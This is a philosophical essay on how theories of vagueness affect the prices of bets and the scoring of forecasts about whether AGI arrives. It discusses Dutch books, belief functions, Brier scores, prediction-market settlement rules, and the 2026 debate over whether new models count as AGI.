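A supervaluationist can price YES at 0.30 and NO at 0.50 without being open to a Dutch book, even though the prices add up to less than 1. Suppose a bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 80 cents. If the outcome is clear, she pays out $1 and loses 20 cents. If it is borderline, neither ticket pays and she keeps the 80 cents. By her own credences, her average result is 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0, so the bets are fair.

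Now suppose she trades on an exchange that settles every question YES or NO. One of the two tickets always pays $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. The bookmaker can take her money without knowing anything about AI, as long as he knows how the exchange settles its questions.

The supervaluationist's mistake was to use prices for a ticket that pays only on truth when she was selling one that pays on the exchange's decision. This doesn't show that her theory is wrong. If she knows that the exchange will force an answer, she should base her prices on which answer it is likely to give. If she thinks the exchange is 80 percent likely to settle a borderline system YES, then YES is worth 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.46 to her and NO is worth 0.54. An epistemicist who expects the same of the exchange gets the same prices. The epistemicist's opinion about the hidden boundary doesn't help her, because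 the people who settle the question can't see it either.

The supervaluationist could also refuse to name a single price. Bradley describes a version of the theory on which the chance of drawing a red marble is a range, from 1/7 if none of the in-between marbles count as red to 5/7 if all of them do. A bettor who thinks this way about AGI would put YES between 0.30 and 0.50 and NO between 0.50 and 0.70. She could buy only at the bottom of each range and sell only at the top, so the bookmaker would have to pay her $1.20 for the pair. De Finetti's method rules this out by making her buy and sell at one price, but real traders often quote different prices for the two. The drawback is that she turns down every offer for YES between 30 and 50 cents, and many of those would be good bets if she expected the exchange to force an answer.

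### Which prices are safe

In *A note on the Dutch Book method* (2001), the logician Jeff Paris extended the Dutch book argument to several non-classical logics. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, explains the general result by asking what a $1 ticket should pay for each status that a sentence can have. A true sentence pays $1 and a false one pays nothing. For any other status, such as "neither" or "half true", somebody has to choose a sum between the two. Once they have done so, a list of prices is safe from a Dutch book exactly when there are credences in the possible cases, adding up to 1, such that

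price of a ticket = the sum, over all the cases, of (credence in the case × what the ticket pays in it).

If every price is an average of this kind, the average gain on any bundle of tickets is zero, so no bundle can lose in every case. The other half of the proof is geometric. Each pair of prices is a point on a graph, with YES on the horizontal axis and NO on the vertical. A clear AGI gives the point (1, 0), because YES pays a dollar and NO pays nothing, and a clear failure gives (0, 1). If these are the only possible cases, the safe prices lie on the straight line between the two points, where the prices add up to 1. The supervaluationist's point (0.3, 0.5) is off this line, so some bundle of tickets loses her money in both cases.

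If there is also a borderline case in which neither ticket pays, it adds the point (0, 0). The safe prices now fill a triangle, and (0.3, 0.5) is inside it. If each ticket instead pays 50 cents in the borderline case, the new point is (0.5, 0.5), which is already on the line, so safe prices still add up to 1. Some logicians think that a sentence can be both true and false. If an exchange paid both tickets in full in such a case, the new point would be (1, 1), and safe prices could add up to anything from 1 to 2. The line and the triangles are convex hulls of the points, and *Nonclassical probability and convex hulls* (Bradley 2016) summarizes these results.

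In this result, a theory of vagueness affects prices only through what tickets pay in borderline cases, and Williams leaves open whether a theory decides that. He distinguishes what a ticket pays from the credence that somebody who knew everything would have in the sentence. Suppose that such a person would be half confident in "AGI and no AGI" but that the ticket pays nothing. Somebody who shares her credence and buys the ticket for 50 cents is sure to lose the money. Williams thinks that a philosopher might derive the right payment from the right credence, derive the credence from the payment, or hold that the two must match. A convergence theorist should prefer to start from the payment, because the bettors choose it.

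### Belief functions

A theorem by Jaffray, which Flaminio and colleagues also describe, helps the convergence theorist more. Jaffray considered bets that people must settle before they know everything, so a ticket pays only if its sentence follows logically from what they have learned by then. He proved that the safe prices for these bets are Dempster–Shafer belief functions.

To build a belief function, one spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities instead of single possibilities. In the illustration, 0.3 goes to the set that contains only "AGI", 0.5 to the set that contains only "no AGI", and 0.2 to the set that contains both, since in that case nothing anyone learns picks out one of them. The belief in a sentence is the total weight on the sets that lie wholly inside it, which is 0.3 for "AGI", 0.5 for "no AGI", 1 for "AGI or no AGI" and 0 for "AGI and no AGI". These match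 the supervaluationist's prices because, as Williams reports, averages of supervaluationist truth-values, with true counting as 1 and everything else as 0, are exactly the Dempster–Shafer belief functions.

But Jaffray didn't assume that any sentence lacks a truth-value. In his game there is an answer, but the people who settle the bet lack the information to reach it, which is how an epistemicist sees a borderline case. So an epistemicist who is offered tickets that pay only if somebody can show that the terms are true should also price them at 0.30 and 0.50. She should price them at 0.40 and 0.60 only if they pay whenever the terms are true, even when nobody can discover this, and no bookmaker could honour such tickets because he wouldn't know when to pay.

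### Paying in proportion to truth

A bet on a borderline case is easier to settle under a degree theory of vagueness, if people can agree on the degrees. In Milne's scheme, the buyer gains her stake multiplied by the difference between the sentence's degree of truth and the price. Someone who buys a $100 ticket on YES at 0.40 gains $10 if "some system is an AGI" turns out true to degree 0.5. Milne shows that to avoid a sure loss, she must price each ticket at the sentence's average degree of truth, weighted by her credences. In 1968 Lotfi Zadeh had defined the probability of a fuzzy event, one that can happen to a degree, in the same way.

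Milne's proof relies on the fact that when a sentence is true to degree *x*, the gain on a ticket for it is *x* times the gain if the sentence is wholly true plus (1 − *x*) times the gain if it is wholly false. So if a bookmaker can't guarantee himself a profit when every sentence is wholly true or wholly false, he still can't when sentences may also be partly true.

Still, paying half for a half-true ticket is a choice. Milne mentions in a footnote that payments could rise with truth differently. Suppose they rise with the square of the degree, so that a half-true ticket pays 25 cents. Then YES is worth 0.35 and NO is worth 0.55, which add up to 0.90. Milne calls the results "distorted" probabilities, and he has a point, because someone could be certain that a sentence is at least half true and still give it a probability of 0.25. But bettors could agree to these terms, and a degree theorist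 would then have to price the YES ticket at 0.35.

Nicholas Smith, whose degree theory appeared earlier, thinks that a credence is an expected degree of truth. On his view, 0.40 is how strongly the bettor ought to believe that some system will be an AGI, whatever tickets are on sale. Two people can have this same credence for different reasons. One might be sure that the best system will be a borderline case, an AGI to degree 0.4. The other might be sure that the best system will either clearly be an AGI or clearly not be one, and think that an AGI is 40 percent likely. They would pay the same for a ticket that pays in proportion to truth. But if the exchange cancelled bets that ended in a borderline case, the first person would be sure that their bet would be cancelled, and the second would be sure that theirs would stand.

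Bradley points out another problem. Smith wants to keep classical logic, in which "AGI or no AGI" is a logical truth, but on the usual rule for "or" its expected degree of truth here is only 0.90. In *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2016), Keefe argues that Smith's account fails, and that we shouldn't expect a theory of vagueness to give a detailed, uniform account of degrees of belief. If she is right, it would be surprising if each theory implied a different price for YES.

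### Schiffer's second kind of partial belief

Schiffer's argument about judges gave the convergence view much of its support, but his theory of borderline cases seems to cause trouble for it here. He thinks that people have a special attitude to such cases, which he calls vagueness-related partial belief. Wright, in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, explains how it differs from ordinary partial belief. Someone who half believes that it will rain tomorrow knows that her evidence could be better, and she thinks that rain is about as likely as not. But she can half believe that a man is bald while looking straight at his head, without thinking that his baldness is likely or unlikely.

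The two attitudes also combine differently. Someone who is half confident in each of two unrelated claims about the weather should be about a quarter confident that both are true. Wright asks us to imagine a metal cube on the border between red and orange and also between warm and hot. People who half accept "it is orange" and half accept "it is warm" don't seem any more reluctant to accept "it is orange and warm", and Wright sees no reason why they should be.

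Suppose that someone who thinks this way uses her partial beliefs as prices for tickets that pay $1 if true. System B is a borderline AGI, and it has caused an accident that is a borderline catastrophe. She prices each of three tickets at 50 cents: "System B is an AGI", "System B is an AGI and the accident was a catastrophe", and "System B is an AGI and the accident was not a catastrophe". A bookmaker sells her the second and third tickets for $1 in total and buys the first from her for 50 cents, which leaves her 50 cents down. If the exchange settles every question YES or NO, she never gets the money back. If it settles the AGI question YES, exactly one of the tickets she bought pays her $1, and she owes $1 on the ticket she sold. If it settles the AGI question NO, none of the tickets pays.

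She would break even if all three tickets paid in proportion to their degree of truth and a statement joined by "and" were only as true as its less true part. She would then receive 50 cents on each of the longer tickets and pay 50 cents on the short one. But Schiffer isn't committed to using such beliefs as prices. Wright thinks that betting behaviour is "obviously inappropriate" as a measure of them, because a borderline case has no outcome to bet on. That is true of the words taken alone, but an exchange with a rule for closing its questions produces an outcome, and a bettor can have ordinary credences about it.

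Wright also describes Tim, who understands vague words as well as anyone but has convinced himself of epistemicism. Tim thinks that each borderline claim has a hidden answer that he may be getting wrong, so he is more doubtful about two of them together than about either alone. Wright uses him to show that a person can understand vague words without having Schiffer's special attitude. Tim's theory of vagueness could also change what he would pay for a bet. He might give 25 cents for a ticket on two borderline claims together that someone closer to Schiffer's ordinary speaker thinks is worth 50. They would have to settle what the ticket pays before either could say that the other was overcharged.

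### Whose standards?

A contextualist has to ask whether the boundary of "AGI" in the bet is the one the word had when the bettors made the bet or the one it has when they settle it. The two could easily differ. Suppose that when they bet, people would call any system that completed at least 150 of the 240 freelance projects an AGI, but by 2030 people have got used to such systems and keep the word for those that complete at least 190. If System B completes 168, YES wins under the earlier boundary and NO wins under the later one.

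If every borderline system in the illustration is like this one, YES is worth 0.50 on the earlier standards and 0.30 on the later ones, a bigger difference than the one between the epistemicist and the supervaluationist. A court would probably prefer the earlier standards, since judges usually look for what the parties meant when they made the agreement. The people who settle questions on an exchange may instead use the word as everybody around them does.

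Other theorists have the same problem if the use of the word changes enough. On epistemicism, for instance, the hidden boundary in 2030 may not be where it was in 2026. Contextualism differs in that the boundary can move in an afternoon, such as when the person settling the bet has just been reading about a stronger system. On any theory, adding "by the standards of informed people on the day of the wager" to the bet settles which date's standards apply, but not what to do if those people would have hesitated.

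### The settlement rule

A convergence theorist can reply that the bettors' prices differed because they were pricing different bets. One assumed that the borderline case would pay a dollar if the hidden truth favored the bet, another that it would pay nothing, and a third that it would pay 50 cents. If the bettors fix the payment in advance, their prices no longer differ.

Suppose they agree to return everyone's stake if the case is borderline. Then only the clear outcomes matter. At a price of *p*, a buyer of YES gains 1 − *p* with credence 0.3 and loses *p* with credence 0.5. She breaks even when 0.3 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.375. NO is worth 0.625 by the same reasoning. The YES price equals the bettor's credence that there will be an AGI, given that the outcome is clear. All three bettors get this price, and all three price "AGI and no AGI" at zero.

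| What happens in a borderline case | YES | NO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither ticket pays | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| NO wins | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Each ticket pays 50 cents | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Everyone gets their stake back | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| A referee decides, and is 80 percent likely to say YES | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Every price in the table is the same for an epistemicist, a supervaluationist and a degree theorist, so by the test in the first section the result is (c), that changing the theory changes nothing. The bettor may not even have two exact credences. Mahtani doubts that most people have credences in ordinary claims precise enough to be 0.352 rather than 0.353. A bettor who can't tell whether her credence is 0.3 or 0.32 will hardly notice the difference between a refund and an even split, though she will notice the difference between a refund and a rule that NO wins.

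These rules all require someone to say which cases are borderline, and the edges of that range are unclear too. In *Bets and Boundaries*, Milne (2008) studied the similar problem of assigning probabilities to events whose limits no evidence can make exact. One of his two solutions treats such an event as a conditional event with a single probability, much as the refund does. He found that this solution behaves well in a very tidy model of imprecision, but that "nothing works well" when the boundaries are less tidy.

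In his earlier paper, Milne suggests letting a conditional bet lapse by degrees as its condition becomes less true, which might make the cutoff less abrupt. Suppose the condition is "the outcome is clear", it is true to degree 0.75, and the sentence bet on is false. Someone who paid $37.50 for a $100 ticket on YES would get back a quarter of her money, or $9.38. One freelance project would then make only a small difference to what anyone won or lost, though the bettors would need to agree on the 0.75.

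### What the exchanges do

The large prediction markets have different rules for unclear outcomes. Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, normally pays $1 per winning share. If traders dispute a result, holders of a separate token called UMA vote for YES, NO or an even split, which pays 50 cents per share. If they always chose the split in borderline cases, YES in the illustration would be worth 0.40.

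They don't always choose it. In 2025 traders on Polymarket bet more than $100 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he wore a dark jacket to a NATO summit. Several news outlets called it a suit, but many traders insisted it wasn't one, and after a dispute the market settled NO. A trader who expects the voters to treat a borderline AGI as they treated the jacket should price YES at 0.30, whatever she thinks about truth-value gaps.

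Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, writes detailed terms for each contract, and its rulebook also lets it settle at a fair market price in some cases where it can't settle YES or NO. It did this in February 2026, when Cardi B danced during the Super Bowl halftime show and traders disagreed about whether she had "performed". Kalshi paid both sides at the last price before it halted trading, while Polymarket settled its own market YES.

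Settling at the last price has the same result as a refund if the price never moves. YES is then worth 0.3 + 0.2 × *p*, and setting this equal to *p* gives 0.375 again. But prices move as the date approaches. Once all the traders know that the best system is borderline and that they will be paid at the last price, a ticket is worth whatever it last traded for. A price of 20 cents would be as stable as one of 70, and somebody with enough money could try to push it either way, so Kalshi has a good reason to use the price from before the confusion started.

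Manifold, which uses play money, usually leaves settlement to the person who wrote the question. She can close it YES, NO, at a percentage, or "N/A", which cancels the trades and returns the stakes. These options suit all three bettors. A degree theorist would settle System B at 68 percent, and a supervaluationist might choose N/A. An epistemicist might also choose a percentage, as her estimate of how likely YES is to be true. The question writer's theory can therefore affect what traders receive. Traders who care about borderline cases should ask her how she would settle them before they buy, because knowing her theory would tell them less. A supervaluationist, for example, could still settle at 50 percent.

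People can also write the question so that its answer depends less on the vague word. A market on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI depends on what the company publishes. There can still be borderline cases, such as a chief executive saying on a podcast that "we basically have it", but they are probably rarer. However, whether a company announces AGI is a different question from whether it has achieved it. A company might announce an AGI that few people would recognise as one, or keep quiet about a real one.

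### A wager on pictures

A small bet about AI shows how people deal with an unclear result they have prepared for. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet $100 with a commenter called Vitor that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to combine several elements correctly in one picture. They chose five descriptions, including one of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. A model would get ten tries at each, and Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

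Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen model. They showed robots in place of the people because Imagen would not draw people. Many readers objected that the details weren't right. Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his raters look at the pictures, and they sided with the objectors. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. In 2025 he tried the descriptions on a newer model from OpenAI, and this time Gwern agreed that he had won.

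The 2022 quarrel was partly about how closely people had looked, which the raters could help with, and partly about how good a picture has to be before it counts as right. On the second question, Wright's view of borderline cases seems fair to both men. He thinks a competent speaker may sincerely give either verdict in such a case, and that we should leave open whether either verdict amounts to knowledge. Alexander could say the picture was right and Vitor could say it wasn't, without either showing that he misunderstood the word.

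The deadline helped the bettors more than any theory of vagueness could have. Alexander only needed a correct set of pictures by June 2025, so a doubtful set in 2022 didn't have to count for either side, and by the end the models had improved enough that the result was no longer close. Similarly, a doubtful system before the end of 2030 wouldn't have to settle a bet on AGI by 2030. But if the best system is still like System B at the deadline, the bettors will need someone like Gwern to judge it, so the bet's value depends partly on how that person is likely to rule.

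## Scoring a forecast whose event turns out borderline

Bettors can agree in advance what a ticket will pay in a borderline case. Forecasters often bet no money, but people still judge them by their records, so someone has to decide how a borderline outcome affects those records.

A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

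The squaring gives people a reason to report their real credences. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, contrasts such rules with a naive one, where your score is the probability you gave to the correct outcome and higher is better. Under the naive rule, someone who is 80 percent confident expects 0.68 points if she says so (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.80 if she claims to be certain. Under the Brier score, she expects a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 80 percent and 0.20 if she claims to be certain. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if reporting your real credence gives you the best expected score.

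### One forecast, several scores

Suppose that in January a forecaster gave a probability of 0.9 to "some system will be an AGI by the end of the year". On 31 December the best system completes 150 of the 240 freelance projects, halfway between 100, which is clearly too few, and 200, which is clearly enough.

An epistemicist thinks that the forecaster scored either 0.01 or 0.81 and that nobody will ever know which. If the hidden boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, her expected score is 0.41. A degree theorist can use the sentence's degree of truth, 0.5, as the outcome, which gives a score of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16.

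A supervaluationist might count every sentence that isn't true as 0, and then the forecast scores 0.81. If the question had been whether *no* system would be an AGI, the same forecaster would have answered 0.1. The claim that no system is an AGI isn't true either, so she would have scored 0.01. The two wordings always give the same score when the outcome is clear, but here she looks like a very bad forecaster under the first and a very good one under the second.

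The supervaluationist can avoid this by calculating the score separately on each precisification. The score is 0.01 on 50 of them and 0.81 on the other 50, so "she scored 0.01 or 0.81" is true, although neither "she scored 0.01" nor "she scored 0.81" is true. An epistemicist would use the same words but mean that one of the two is her actual score.

| How the scorer treats the borderline case | 0.9 on "AGI" | 0.1 on "no AGI" |
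| --- | --- | --- |
| There is a hidden answer (epistemicism) | 0.01 or 0.81, unknowable | The same |
| The outcome is the degree of truth, 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A truth-value gap counts as not true | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| The standards of one date apply (contextualism) | 0.01 or 0.81, depending on the date | The same |
| The scorer annuls the question | None | None |

These differences can change who wins a tournament. Suppose three forecasters answered 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the outcome is 0.5, as the degree theorist holds, they score 0.16, 0.01 and 0.09, and the second wins. If the gap counts as 0, they score 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04, and the third wins. If the epistemicist assigns a probability of 0.5, the expected scores are 0.41, 0.26 and 0.34. Each is 0.25 higher than the degree theorist's score, so the ranking is the same. The two rankings match whenever the epistemicist's probability equals the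 degree theorist's degree of truth.

If an organiser announces beforehand what number a borderline outcome will get, the choice of theory no longer affects the scores. Forecasters can then adjust their answers, and under the Brier score the best answer is the expected value of the number the outcome will get.

### Accuracy when nobody keeps score

A forecaster may also want her credences to be close to the truth. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used this aim, instead of bets, to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose for the moment that every system either is an AGI or isn't, and that someone has a credence of 0.3 in "AGI" and 0.5 in "no AGI". She could switch to 0.4 and 0.6. If there is an AGI, the sum of her squared errors falls from 0.74 to 0.72, and if there isn't, it falls from 0.34 to 0.32. She would be more accurate either way, and she can work this out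 without knowing anything about AI. Joyce showed that, for many ways of measuring accuracy, whenever credences break the laws of probability, some other credences are more accurate whatever the truth is.

Williams (2012), in *Gradational Accuracy and Nonclassical Semantics*, extended the argument to theories on which some sentences are neither true nor false, or are true to a degree. Williams measures the error in a credence by comparing it with the credence an all-knowing agent would have, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. For a borderline sentence it might be 0, if we think of the sentence as neither true nor false, or ½, if we think of it as half true. As before, credences that are not a weighted average of the all-knowing agent's possible credences have a rival that is more accurate in every case.

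Whether credences of 0.3 in "AGI" and 0.5 in "no AGI" are rational depends on what credences an all-knowing agent would have in a borderline case. If she would reject both sentences, giving each credence 0, the squared errors in that case add up to 0.34, against 0.52 for the rival credences of 0.4 and 0.6. The rival then doesn't have the lower error in every case, so nothing is wrong with the original credences. If she would half believe each sentence, the sums are 0.04 and 0.02, so the rival has the lower error in every case and the original credences are irrational. Williams notes that, for the Brier score, this result is essentially the same as the one about Dutch books.

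The accuracy argument is more awkward for the convergence view than the Dutch book argument. Two bettors can agree that a borderline ticket pays nothing, but they can't settle by agreement what an all-knowing agent would believe. If the theory of vagueness settles that, it affects what people ought to believe even if they never bet or enter a tournament. The three bettors who gave a 30 percent chance to a clear AGI by 2030 and a 20 percent chance to a borderline one should then have different credences in "AGI". The right credence is 0.3 if a gap calls for rejection, and 0.4 if the borderline sentence would be half true.

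Supervaluationism probably doesn't settle how to score such a forecast. Williams assumes that an all-knowing agent would give a credence of 0 to a sentence that is neither true nor false, but he doesn't derive this from the existence of such truth-value gaps. *Nonclassical probability and convex hulls* allows a credence of 0, ½ or 1. Tim Maudlin, writing about paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is not true", holds that a truth-value gap gives no guidance about what to believe. If borderline sentences are like that, there is nothing to compare a forecast with, and it is sensible not to score it. So supervaluationism gives a forecaster advice only when combined with a further claim about belief, which a convergence theorist can treat as an added norm. This reply works less well against Nicholas Smith, because he identifies credence with expected degree of truth.

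### What annulment leaves out of a record

Metaculus usually resolves a yes-or-no question YES or NO, but it resolves it as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for instance because news reports conflict. Since April 2023 it has also been able to annul a question if "reality is clear but the question is not". If a system is a borderline case of AGI and everyone accepts its test results, annulment seems to fit. An epistemicist might prefer "Ambiguous", since she thinks there is a truth of the matter that nobody can establish. Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so her preference would change only the label, which is result (b).

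Metaculus defends annulment as fair. If two people read a question carefully and reasonably understand it differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of her own. But annulment also makes records harder to read. Metaculus promises in its *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* to avoid annulment as far as possible.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 events, of which 72 clearly happen, 8 clearly don't, and 20 are borderline. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90 percent forecasts come true about 90 percent of the time. If the platform annuls the 20 borderline questions, 72 of her remaining 80 forecasts come true, or exactly 90 percent, and her average Brier score is 0.09. If each borderline event counts as half an event, her rate is 82 percent and her score is 0.104. If borderline events count as not happening,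 her rate is 72 percent and her score is 0.234.

The 20 missing questions are also unlikely to be a random sample. Questions that depend on words like "AGI", "catastrophe" and "loss of control" will drop out more often than questions about unemployment rates and election results, most of which will be scored. Her calibration then reflects how well she forecasts clear cases, and somebody deciding whether to trust her about AGI may not notice this.

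Annulment also changes what an honest forecast means. Suppose someone thinks there is an 18 percent chance of a clear AGI by the end of the year, a 2 percent chance of a clear failure and an 80 percent chance of a borderline system. Only the clear outcomes count, so her best answer is 0.18 ÷ 0.20, or 0.9. A reader will probably think this means AGI is almost certain. If the year ends with a borderline system, she gets no credit for having expected it.

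The distortion is worst when a question can only resolve YES or not resolve at all. A forecaster who thinks YES is 1 percent likely should still answer close to 100 percent, because she loses nothing if the event never happens. Metaculus warns that such questions create bad incentives unless it annuls them.

A scorer can instead put a number on the borderline case. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a Manifold user recommends rulings such as "this counts as 75% YES". This keeps hard cases in the record but gives a lot of power to whoever picks the number. With an outcome of 0.75, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 both score 0.0225. The 0.9 forecast would score better if the outcome were set at 0.76, and the 0.6 forecast if it were set at 0.74.

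### Criteria in place of the word

Question writers, like bettors, can avoid much of this by not relying on the vague word. Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and suggests asking for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Forecasts of that number can be scored, but a country could lose many points without collapsing.

Metaculus did something similar with AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which opened in January 2020, concedes that AGI is "rather difficult to precisely define". It then defines an AGI as a single system that can do four things:

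- reliably pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
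- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. If people dispute whether a system meets the criteria, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

Borderline cases are still possible under these criteria, because "reliably", "robust" and "unified" are vague and the three voters may disagree about them. But there are probably far fewer borderline cases than for "AGI". Where the criteria are clear, a supervaluationist and an epistemicist get the same score, which is result (c).

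The criteria may not match what people mean by the word. A system could do most office work and still fail because its training data contained ten SAT exams, which seems likely for a model that learned from much of the public internet. Another system could pass all four tests and be unable to hold down a job. Metaculus seems to have accepted this point, because the question about this milestone now has a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). In a copy of that page from autumn 2025, the forecasters' estimate was October 2027, while their estimate for a separate question about the first "general AI system" was June 2033, so quoting either date as the forecast for AGI means choosing a definition.

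For questions it thinks may be especially important, Metaculus also uses Resolution Councils, which are one or more named people with the authority to close a question. That keeps more of the original wording, but forecasters must then predict the council's ruling.

### Asking whether a panel will agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, combines a definition with a vote. Between April and May 2026, it surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert answered 80 percent. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and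 the median superforecaster in 2047.

The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Some occupations could still be borderline cases of "mainly non-physical". The vote would then settle the question, since either more than half of the panellists agree or they don't.

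But what the panellists will say is a different question from whether AGI will exist. The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, about an earlier question on whether AI progress by 2030 would be "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely, and that the panel would pick "rapid" with a probability of 90 percent if progress was rapid and 20 percent if it wasn't. She should then put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 percent. The institute had asked a third question, what percentage of the panellists would choose "rapid", but its report described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after the criticism.

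The same calculation works for a borderline AGI. The bettors' credences are again 0.3 for a clear case, 0.2 for a borderline one and 0.5 for a clear failure. If a majority would say "AGI" with a probability of 95 percent in a clear case, 60 percent in a borderline one and 5 percent in a clear failure, the chance of a majority is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.43. Supervaluationists and epistemicists can both accept this number if they expect the same votes.

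Defenders of different theories of vagueness would disagree about whether the vote had answered the original question, just as they disagreed about what the contract panel did when it verified System B, but the forecasters would get the same scores either way.

The institute's main defence is that it wants to check its panellists' accuracy, and in 2030 people may disagree about which kind of progress took place. Its researcher Ezra Karger adds that someone may be too stubborn to change his own view and still predict his colleagues well. titotal answers that one number can't separate a forecaster's view of progress from his view of the panel. Someone who says that a "rapid" verdict is 50 percent likely may think rapid progress is 50 percent likely and trust the panel, or may think that the panel answers at random.

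In an earlier tournament on threats to humanity's survival, forecasters also had to predict one another's forecasts, because nobody could score the long-run questions for decades. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters at this task put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the bottom fifth put it at 7 percent. It suggests this is because the top group understood the opposing arguments better. But people whose own views are close to the average may also find the average easier to guess.

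titotal's remedy is to ask more than one question: how likely the panellist thinks rapid progress is, what she expects the panel to say, and how many of the others would agree with her if she turned out to be right. Only the answers about the panel can earn a score. The first answer is the one most readers of the survey want, and if the result is borderline nobody will be able to mark it without choosing one of the rules in the table above.

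## What a forecaster may say about a borderline event

When a platform annuls a question, nobody gets a score, but the forecasters may still want to say how they did. They had reason to ask after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The non-profit ARC Prize published scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, all of which humans can solve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a second set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

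Many people compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

### Had AGI arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials (Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived.

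Huang had already said that AGI had arrived in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had proposed the unusual test of whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, pointed out that Huang didn't mention that test in September.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, disagreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI, though he called his judgement very tentative. He preferred to test for AGI with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had bet on in 2024, such as writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Both men count success on eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality.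 After Huang's post, Marcus credited Astra with one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts, on the grounds that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

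ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It wrote that it was "not claiming" that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking. These statements are weaker than a denial, such as the economist Basil Halperin's remark to Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

By the end of the year people were making larger claims about newer systems. Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in November, but added in One Useful Thing that we are probably not there yet if AGI means an AI that can consistently run a business by itself, which is close to the test Huang thought AI had already passed in March. Later that month an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model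 Claude. Elon Musk wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived (Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still couldn't drive a car under all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*). Both views appear in the subheading of VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), which says we are not yet in a Singularity but "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

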